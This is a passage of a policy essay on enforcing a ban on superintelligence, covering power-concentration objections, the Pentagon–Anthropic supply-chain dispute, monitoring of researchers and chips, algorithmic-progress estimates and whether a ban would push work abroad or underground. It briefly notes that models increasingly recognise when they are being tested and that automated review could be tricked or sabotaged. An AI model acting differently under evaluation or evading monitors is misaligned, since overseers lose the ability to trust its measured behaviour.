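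Ball also predicted that a licensing body would outgrow its purpose. General-purpose AI affects almost every occupation, so the regulator would need very broad authority, and people whose jobs or profits AI threatened would try to use that authority. They might demand, for example, that the regulator approve a model for sale only if it would cause no job losses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ball said his big concern was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement and so bring about the world it was trying to avoid.

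Despite that worry, Ball supports some AI regulation. He told Tegmark that liability law cannot handle the worst disasters, because the damages would exceed what any company could pay. He also came to support SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, after concluding from OpenAI's o1 model that risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks had grown. But he rejects a system that requires official approval before anyone may proceed. Tegmark's graded rules would reduce the damage from such a system, but they would not stop interest groups from lobbying to move more products into the strict category.

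Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that OpenAI hired Ball in June 2026 to lead a new policy team. By August his title was Head of Strategic Futures, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Ball made his argument about monopoly before he joined the company, and the job doesn't weaken it, but a ban would now stop some of his employer's most ambitious work.

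### Vague rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries more about the government than about any approved laboratory. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), he argued that the vocabulary of AI risk would give an aspiring despot a powerful weapon. Officials could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" to cover almost anything. They might call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, or treat a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security.

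His example was a dispute that had just broken out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a power Congress created in 2018 to keep components made by China's Huawei out of military hardware. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Patel thought the Pentagon had every right to refuse the contract, since no army wants a supplier who can switch off its equipment. But he objected to the attempt to damage the rest of Anthropic's business by making contractors such as Amazon and Google keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

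Courts have since disagreed about the designation. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck it down, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Even so, two weeks later the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

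On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that 
Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. Lin's ruling against the other designation stayed in effect.

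On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Later that month, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

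None of this involved a law about superintelligence, so an advocate of a ban could say that governments can already bully AI companies and a ban would add little to that power. But if officials could do this much with a law about Chinese components, Patel would not want to give them one written specifically for AI. I think Patel has the stronger argument, because a company can survive the loss of Pentagon contracts but would have to stop frontier development if it lost its licence.

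His objection does not apply equally to every kind of ban. A rule against training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP gives officials little room for interpretation, because a model's criticism of tariffs doesn't affect whether its training exceeded the limit. The danger comes from the parts of a ban that require judgement, and the Scher draft has several, including a list of approved training techniques, exemptions for specialised systems and a power to pause runs that show worrying abilities.

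Tegmark's standards would call for much more judgement. He avoids defining superintelligence by asking experts to decide whether a harm is acceptable, so a government that appointed compliant experts could refuse any model it disliked. Writing numerical thresholds into the law would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but Ball objects that such thresholds will forbid useful systems, and they would need repeated revision as algorithms improve. The law could instead use thresholds to decide who needs permission and require officials to publish their reasons for every refusal, which would help somewhat with both problems.

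### Concentration of power without a ban

Advocates can also reply that unrestrained development would concentrate power even more than enforcement would. Mowshowitz writes that, whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction, superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who is not developing it. One reason is that rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. Patel recalls the East German border guards who in 1989 refused to shoot people trying to cross the Berlin Wall. A leader who controlled an army of perfectly obedient machines would not have to persuade anyone to follow orders.

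Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised a version of this concern with Ball, suggesting that military AI that simply follows instructions would attract anyone who wanted to seize power and keep it. Ball granted that AI might become far better than people at military planning but thought that humans would keep the decisions about war and peace. He had also found in government that the armed forces struggle to adopt AI at all. Even if current efforts succeed, he expected connecting all their equipment to take 15 to 20 years, and some nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. Slow adoption is somewhat reassuring about a democracy's armed forces, but less so about autocracies, which Ball called harder to model, or about a small group that could seize power without all of that equipment being connected.

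A critic can also deny that superintelligence would end up in few hands. Patel expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry, and today's best capabilities to be available to almost everyone within a year. He adds that if only one organisation could build overwhelmingly powerful AI, it should not be a private company. His opposition to government control therefore depends partly on his forecast of competition, which would be wrong if recursive self-improvement gave one laboratory an insurmountable lead.

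This reasoning compares a ban with a future that contains superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the ban's enforcers would behave well. Ball has little reason to object to the comparison, since he told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence was at least 80% likely within 20 years. But it helps the advocates' case only to the extent that their forecast is credible. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive late or spread widely can accept the comparison and still prefer no ban.

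The reply is also weaker for surveillance than for coups. Patel estimates that having AI watch all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, or about $315 per camera. The estimate is based on a model examining one frame every ten seconds, with each frame taking 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) and a million tokens costing 10 cents. Patel expects the cost of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the annual bill to about $300 million after two years.

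The models in this calculation already exist, and anyone can download them. A ban on superintelligence that let people keep existing AI would not stop these models from being used for surveillance, including by the ban's own enforcers. Preventing AI-powered surveillance requires a different law, such as the one Patel proposes to limit how governments use AI. Countries could pass it with or without a ban.

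### Safeguards against abuse

If governments adopted a ban, they could divide control of the inspectors. The Scher draft requires both American and Chinese officials to approve large training runs, so neither country can quietly exempt a company it favours. Inspectors from a rival power also have little reason to hide a host government's misdeeds. But the two governments could agree to exempt each other, which would come close to the cartel that Ball fears. The 15-member council in the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty makes such a bargain harder, though not impossible. Neither arrangement would restrain a government's own police, who would carry out most of the enforcement against its citizens.

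Courts could restrain the police. A sensible rule might allow routine inspections at declared data centres but require a judicial warrant, based on specific evidence, to search a home, an office or an undeclared laboratory. But warrants offer little protection if the law behind them is too broad. Patel recalls that the US National Security Agency once collected every American phone record under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and that a secret court approved the programme for years. To prevent this from happening again, legislators would need to define the required evidence narrowly, publish the court's rulings and let someone argue against the government.

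The Anthropic case is moderately encouraging about courts, because a judge said that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of a company. But the appeals court deferred to the military's assessment of its own needs, and a ban's enforcers would constantly invoke national security. The case also involved months of litigation. A large company can pay lawyers while it waits, but a university group that lost its computers might break up before it won. Some countries also have no independent courts, and requiring a warrant does not protect people if the judge answers to the ruling party.

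Automated checks could reduce what inspectors learn. A device attached to a cluster of chips could monitor how they ran and send a signal only when the pattern looked like forbidden training. Officials would never see the code, the data or the customers' questions, a large gain in privacy over having inspectors read files. This would work only if all parties could examine the device's software and had to agree on any change, since otherwise an update might make it look for something else. If the device could also shut the chips down, whoever sent that command would have more power than any inspector.

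Expiry dates would force governments to defend their powers in public from time to time. The Scher draft sets one for emergency changes to its limits. A legislature could also set them for search powers, restrictions on research and the inspectors' budget. But governments may come to renew these measures routinely. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out.

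It would be better for the enforcement powers to expire than for the ban itself to end on a fixed date, because developers could prepare for that date. Governments would also have to choose who must agree to renewal. If every member must consent, no group can keep the system going over the others' objections, but any single member can end it. Renewal by majority would make the ban more likely to last, but it would also make it more likely that enforcers who had grown too powerful would stay in place.

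## How far monitoring would have to reach into research

How quickly AI methods improve largely determines whether enforcers would have to monitor researchers as well as data centers. Better methods let developers build more capable AI with the same chips, so governments would have to keep lowering any limit on chips or stop the research that improves those methods.

### What it costs to invent a better method

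Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a government might hope that limiting chips would also stop the research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also worked on the Scher draft, checked this against 36 past innovations. All were used in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.) For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP used in its experiments and work out how much computing power the researchers had.

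Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The eight chips used for the transformer in 2017 together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. The experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/250 of the amount at which the Scher draft would require permission. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

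Barnett then asked which of these methods researchers could still have developed under a cap. They could have developed about half with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Eight H100s could now repeat that training within three days. The Scher draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without inspection, so its chip limits alone would still have allowed at least half of this research.

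These figures could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that confirmed an idea in larger models, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with fewer chips could run them for longer or design experiments that need less computing power. Barnett also could not include what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and did not study the later stages of training.

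The amount of hardware used to develop each new method has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a 16-chip limit would block most new methods. But the trend may partly reflect the hardware researchers had available rather than what they needed.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives advocates of chip limits more reason for hope. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, put back older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most changes had improved efficiency by less than a factor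 of two, and all the changes tested had together improved it by less than a factor of ten.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They estimated by extrapolation that the gain was about 350-fold at the scale of notable models in 2023. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data also helped large models most. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

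The two studies are compatible, because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to invent a method, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a method helps at different scales. The transformer took little compute to invent and helps most in large models. A small team could make the next such discovery under a ban, but without a large cluster it would gain much less from the discovery and might not recognise it. Scher notes that people in the industry also report the opposite problem, that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

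Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to the Scher draft and concludes that a fixed training limit would hold up better than its drafters assumed, so governments would have less need to ban and monitor research. The same reasoning counts against plans that let training runs keep growing while governments suppress new methods. At a large enough scale, even a crude transformer beats an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, and researchers could hardly miss an advantage that large. A government that wants to leave researchers alone therefore has to keep the training limit fixed.

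How much to trust this result depends on how well it extrapolates to larger models. The largest models in the experiments had about 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found such methods because companies were scaling up and wanted them. With a cap in place, researchers would presumably look for methods that suit small models, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

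### How quickly a fixed limit erodes

If better methods make training *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* FLOP allows as much as *C* × *g*ᵗ FLOP would have allowed at the start. Researchers call this larger amount effective compute. The Scher draft assumes a threefold annual gain, so a fixed limit would allow 3⁵ = 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If restrictions slowed research to a tenth of that logarithmic rate, the limit would allow 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as much.

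Threefold a year is probably too low for recent progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. The best current estimate is probably in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, who also worked on the study behind the threefold figure. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes better training data and the later stages of training, which most earlier estimates largely left out.

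| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute after 5 years | With research at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9× | 25× | 1.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 41× | 1.4× |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 243× | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100,000× | 3.2× |
| Epoch AI, top of range | 50× | about 310 million× | 7.1× |

By Barnett's figures, the frontier training runs of 2025 used 10 to 100 times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At Ho's rate, a legal training run could match them after one or two years. At the slowest rate in the table, it would take about four to seven years. If governments slowed research to a tenth of Ho's rate, it would take 10 to 20 years.

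Ho's figure is the best guide to what has happened, but it probably overstates how quickly a fixed limit would erode. Some of the gain came from using more compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and a ban would stop that. Some also came from distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output, which helps the small model catch up with the larger one but cannot by itself take it much further. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, but for the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Under a ban, small models would therefore quickly approach the level of the best existing ones and probably improve more slowly after that.

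The slow estimates are uncertain too, because Forethought worked from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, and its rate comes almost entirely from the invention of the transformer. A fixed limit might last for decades without another invention of that size, but it might fail within a year or two if one occurs.

The table's last column also assumes that progress slows in proportion to the cut in effort. Economists usually expect it to slow less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a standard model in which the rate of progress depends on effort raised to a power λ, between 0 and 1. If λ were a half, cutting effort to 10% would leave 32% of the original rate, and a field that had been gaining tenfold a year would still gain 38-fold over five years. Governments would have to cut effort to 1% to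 slow progress to a tenth of its original rate. Scher guesses informally that a criminal prohibition would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

### What inspectors would do in laboratories and data centres

Scher's catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing restricted research. Eight are for uncovering hidden projects, 12 apply to declared organisations, five to declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could keep serving their existing models, but would have to accept monitoring because their staff could easily do forbidden work.

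Scher ranks the mechanisms by priority. Ranked instead by how much of people's work they expose, from least to most, the main ones for declared laboratories and chips are:

1. Under pre-publication review, laboratories send their results to officials before publishing them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of patent applications.
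2. In automated code review, an AI system scans a laboratory's code and experiment logs and reports only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. Inspectors would need to know that the scan always runs and that nobody has tricked or sabotaged it.
3. For inference monitoring, software checks what users type and what models answer for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses. This exposes little about most people, but it covers every customer.
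4. Resident auditors work full-time inside the laboratory, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.
5. Monitoring software records what researchers do on their work devices. Many companies and classified government offices use it, but letting outside inspectors oversee it would be new.
6. In controlled work environments, researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices, as people who handle classified information often do, while inspectors check network activity and door records.

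The order would be different if the list were ranked by interference with science. Pre-publication review reveals less than anything else on the list, but it is the only measure meant to stop people from telling others what they have learned. Computer scientists often share code publicly while still working on it, and in high-risk fields they would have to stop.

Inspecting code might achieve much of what a research ban would, without monitoring researchers. Inspectors would read the code of each permitted training run and reject any relevant method that was not already known. A team could still invent a method on a few unregistered chips, but could not use it on the large, monitored clusters. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods need large scale, this restriction would remove most of the value of such inventions. It would not stop a team from using them on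 a large cluster that inspectors had failed to find.

Outside testers could also look for models that improve more than the rules should allow. This would not require monitoring staff, but it is unreliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and researchers cannot predict well how capable a training run will make a model.

Scher prefers automated checks that pass only suspicious cases to a human. He warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research and widen surveillance, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by implementing them badly. He thinks whistleblower programmes pose little such risk, while some of the other tools would need "extremely careful implementation". The warning matters most for monitoring software and controlled workplaces, which collect a lot of information about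 people who have done nothing wrong.

### How many people they would watch

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate the number in the thousands if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, and in the tens of millions if it includes all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. They think tens of thousands is reasonable. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It treaty cite David Luan, who said in 2025, when he led an AI laboratory at Amazon, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

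Monitoring tens of thousands of specialists could be harsh for them, though it is not mass surveillance in the usual sense. Article IX of the treaty suggests that international inspectors might interview researchers and that governments might track their employment and whereabouts. This would apply to people who worked on restricted topics when it was legal and to people now working in neighbouring fields. The notes raise the possibility of extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The article also has milder provisions, including a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident.

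The number would probably change. It covers people who have rare skills today, and new students could learn those skills during a decades-long ban. Neighbouring fields are also hard to define. Officials might disagree about whether a statistician who works on faster optimisation belongs on the list. If they kept adding people to be safe, the list could grow towards the millions in the higher estimate.

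### When AI systems do the research

All these numbers are based on the assumption that people do the research, which is becoming less true. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees.

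Between August and October, the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's results.

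AI could also make small clusters more useful. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight AI research problems and measured how much experimental compute they needed to match the best of 24 human experts. A model that matches the experts with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. If that carried over to real projects, such a model would let 16 uninspected H100s do the experimental work of 32. Efficiency on these tasks has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. A ban would halt that improvement, but people would keep the models they already had, so a later ban would leave them with models that are better at research.

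According to Scher, most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but it will need only compute once models are good enough. That would make a ban harder to enforce, because the threat of prison does not deter copies of a program and officials cannot interview everyone who might run one. But reading an AI agent's logs raises fewer objections than reading a researcher's messages. Monitoring could therefore shift from people back to chips, which would be better for privacy if inspectors could find the chips.

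Human inspectors could not do this by reading. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Resident auditors would have to rely on automated review, and someone would have to check that review. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would resemble the resident auditors in Scher's catalogue, except that the company can set the terms. METR's redacted report shows why a treaty would need to have someone other than the company set them.

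Automated research also weakens the Scher draft's assumption that people could safely keep using existing models, since the 2026 evidence suggests that these models already do part of the research. Governments might then have to control inference as well as training. They could allow chips to run only approved models, but the nearest precedent, copy-protection software for films and music, has a poor record. They could instead screen every conversation on monitored chips. Either way, a ban adopted in late 2026 would need more monitoring of ordinary AI use than the same ban a year earlier.

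How much AI researchers could achieve without more chips is uncertain. Tadepalli models a self-sustaining acceleration in which neither the chips nor the number of human researchers increases. For this to happen, AI systems must take over a growing share of research tasks and get more research out of each unit of compute. Both are necessary because automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work, while efficiency gains alone leave the pace of research limited by the tasks that still need humans. Each doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling on each measure. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07 doublings, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulations.

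Tadepalli warns against treating that 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which a ban would restrict, so the figure probably overstates the danger from a project that stayed within the limits. It is still high enough that a government could not assume that holding the number of chips fixed would stop progress.

### Freedom of inquiry

Even advocates such as Scher and colleagues call banning research "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they worry that research would erode the chip limits. They also worry that someone might develop a different approach to AI that needed far less compute, against which chip limits would offer little protection.

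If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* adds that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, the measures against superintelligence would have to become more onerous and fail sooner. The advocates' best reply to the surveillance objection is that monitoring some tens of thousands of specialists now might prevent governments from having to monitor everyone's computer later.

The same page accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking privately about better algorithms, and that some may share results through an underground network. It estimates that banning publication would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. That figure is a guess and is hard to reconcile with Scher's figure, under which 1% to 10% of the effort would continue. The share of people deterred also matters less if AI agents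 do the work, because a few undeterred people could run many agents.

But a research ban would forbid people to investigate and publish ideas before anyone had shown them to be harmful. The nuclear precedents only partly justify this. A warhead design has few uses besides making warheads, but a better way to train a model can be useful in almost any field that uses AI. Barnett's list includes byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces, and AdamW, a way of adjusting a model's parameters. Even the transformer paper was mainly about translation, and an official reading it in 2017 would have had little reason to suppress it. Scher agrees that the effects of research are hard to predict. Officials would therefore miss important discoveries or forbid much harmless work, and a cautious agency would probably do the latter.

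Some of the lost work would be safety research, because making models safer often requires testing new ways of training them. A proposal for such a project can look much like one for restricted research, and an agency that refused it could prolong the ban.

These objections are much stronger against a ban on ideas than against limits on experiments. Ethics boards already review studies on human subjects before they begin, and regulators review clinical trials, without stopping scientists from writing about medicine. Governments could leave papers and small experiments alone and require approval only for using new methods in large training runs. Under such a rule, the inventors of the transformer could have run all their original experiments and published the results, but nobody could have used the design in a large model without permission.

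This compromise gives up some security, because anyone with an undeclared cluster could read the same papers. It would be a reasonable place to start if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale. Governments could test small models regularly and consider restricting publication if the models were improving faster than expected. Scher and colleagues would probably consider that too slow, since a breakthrough as large as the transformer could come with little warning, and restrictions imposed afterward would not undo what people had already read.

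## The argument that a ban would move development to secret or reckless actors

If governments let researchers publish new methods and only forbade their use in large training runs, anyone beyond the reach of the ban could still use them. Critics expect such people to take over the work that law-abiding developers gave up. They usually make this objection in a single sentence, but it contains four claims, and each could be true without the others:

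- Companies and researchers move to countries where the work is still legal.
- Governments exempt their armed forces, and development continues there.
- Private groups carry on in defiance of the law.
- The most careful developers stop first, so careless ones take the lead.

The claim that development would move abroad applies mainly to national bans. A military exemption could appear in a national law or in a treaty. Some people would break either kind of ban, but this would be much easier if foreign data centres could legally serve them. The claim that careful developers would stop while reckless ones continued best fits a voluntary pause or a national ban. Under a treaty, the worry is instead that honest governments would stop while others cheated.

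### Work that moves abroad

Few people in this debate deny that a national ban would push some work abroad. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good*, an opinion piece about a proposed American moratorium on building data centres, warns that it "would ensure that someone else wins". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), Giulio Prisco's response to the Statement on Superintelligence, predicts that a Western ban would send research to less regulated countries and give China a monopoly. Prisco wants superintelligence built and considers it humanity's cosmic destiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants it banned, also dismisses national laws, writing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country.

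Advocates complain that critics keep arguing against a unilateral pause when nobody has proposed one. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly suggests negotiating a mutual pause with China, and an opponent answers each time that America cannot pause alone.

Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), avoids that mistake by accepting that advocates want a treaty and asking what Congress would pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just introduced the data-centre moratorium. Its potential supporters worry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and almost all of these causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does. A domestic moratorium could satisfy most of these supporters before the next presidential primaries, but a treaty would take far longer. Leicht therefore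 expects politicians to pass the domestic law, campaign on it and promise to deal with the rest of the world later. Meanwhile, compute, money and talent would move outside democratic control. A later treaty could still fail if a single country refused to join and became a "compute haven". Some countries would be tempted by the investment and the chance to defy an unpopular America.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a published rebuttal, predicts that the national security establishment would fight any unilateral halt, leading the president to either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. It also questions whether safety advocates could be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms. Leicht replied that the rebuttal's prediction is just as delicate, because it requires security officials to be powerful enough to hold up a popular bill during months or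 years of negotiation, but not powerful or interested enough to kill it. Both sides are guessing about a fairly precise balance of political forces, so neither prediction deserves much confidence.

The history of the bill slightly favours the rebuttal. According to Sanders's summary, the United States would ban exports of advanced AI chips to any country without comparable laws. Yudkowsky recalls telling the sponsors of what seems to be the same proposal that a purely national ban would not protect anyone. He says they then added a provision of this kind, though he isn't sure that he influenced them. Leicht knows about the export clause but thinks it inadequate, because supply chains can move and other countries can pool the chips they already have. The clause could also be dropped before the final vote.

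Some people would accept even the version that Leicht fears. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, says that an American moratorium on training runs above the current frontier would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no progress on enforcement abroad and no limits on chips or algorithms. The disagreement is over whether it matters who builds superintelligence. Leicht does not want democracies to lose the advantage of controlling most of the supply chain. According to the rebuttal, the race probably ends in extinction whoever is ahead, so a slower race is better even with a worse leader.

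Leicht has a good argument against making a data-centre moratorium the first step, but it is much weaker against a law that would take effect only once China had accepted equivalent limits. Congress could write such a law, but Leicht's point is roughly that it would give politicians nothing to campaign on in the primaries.

### Work that moves into the military

Bostrom's warning about national-security exemptions is harder to test, because no country has passed a ban that contains one. Advocates of a ban reject such exemptions. Yudkowsky's 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." Legislators have allowed them in ordinary AI rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

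Frontier companies and security agencies already work closely together. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, describes an American executive order from June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test for identifying the most capable models and sets up a voluntary scheme that gives officials confidential access to them for up to 30 days before wider release. Two days after the order, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. On the same day, according to a National University of Singapore (NUS) commentary, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

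Using a finished model is different from developing a better one, so these arrangements don't show that armed forces could replace the companies. But a ban with an exemption would make it easier for them to try, because thousands of experts would be looking for work and owners of idle data centres would need tenants. A military programme would not need customers or investors, but without sales to pay for its chips it would need a great deal of public money, which a legislature could refuse.

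A national ban that exempted the government might replace several competing companies with one secret programme. The same exemption in an international agreement would be worse, because every major power could claim it, leaving governments free to run an arms race even though civilian competition was banned.

### Groups that break the law

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) contains the best-known version of the argument that a ban would drive development underground. Nora Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would appear in countries that had paused development, and would avoid detection by training their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not. In her view, they would presumably care much less about safety than legal laboratories. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join foreign laboratories, perhaps by working remotely.

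Belrose's argument depends on her explicit assumption that the pause is not international. The illegal laboratory in her argument is a few people with laptops and an account at a foreign data centre. If inspectors were watching that data centre too, the group would have to hide its own chips or persuade a government to hide them. Her argument is a good reason to expect evasion of a national ban, but little reason to expect evasion of a treaty that covers the large clusters.

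Prisco's warning is broader. He imagines terrorists and criminal organisations building artificial superintelligence (ASI) from leaked code or in underground laboratories, and adapts the old slogan about guns: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it." A drug cartel could certainly run a stolen model, but training a much better one would be far harder. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that campaigns for an international pause, points out in its *FAQ* that frontier development takes "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of extremely complex hardware. That is a strong reply for now, but it will weaken if better algorithms reduce the hardware needed and AI agents replace the engineers.

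A ban would also remove much of what makes the field move quickly. Yudkowsky describes AI researchers as competing for fame and fortune while each contributes to solving the same problem. People developing AI illegally could not raise money on the stock market, advertise for staff or gain a reputation by publishing, and they would seldom learn what others working illegally had discovered. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that research would "slow down a lot if it were illegal", even though a few people in the industry already say that AI should replace humanity and might continue despite a ban.

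This reply is strong for private groups but weak for states, because a government can pay for a covert project out of its defence budget, recruit people by appealing to patriotism and circulate secret papers among its own laboratories. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* concedes that the benefits might tempt a rogue state to develop AI in secret, and that a country that refused to cooperate would then reach superintelligence first. It proposes a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action.

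### Whether the careful would stop first

A law that binds every company in a country stops careful and reckless developers alike. The shift to reckless actors that critics fear happens between countries, or between companies if the pause is voluntary. Yudkowsky agrees with the critics about voluntary pauses. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would replace him, and if Google stopped all its AI research, the researchers would go elsewhere. He concludes that only a universal ban would help.

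*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* disputes the argument even for the case where Anthropic stops on its own. In a discussion of the essay, its author calls it "really far from obvious" that worse developers would simply move ahead, because a unilateral pause would have a huge impact on everyone else. Politicians might well take a company's warning more seriously if it was giving up revenue. The effect would depend on rivals and governments reacting before the company lost its lead, and nobody has tested whether they would.

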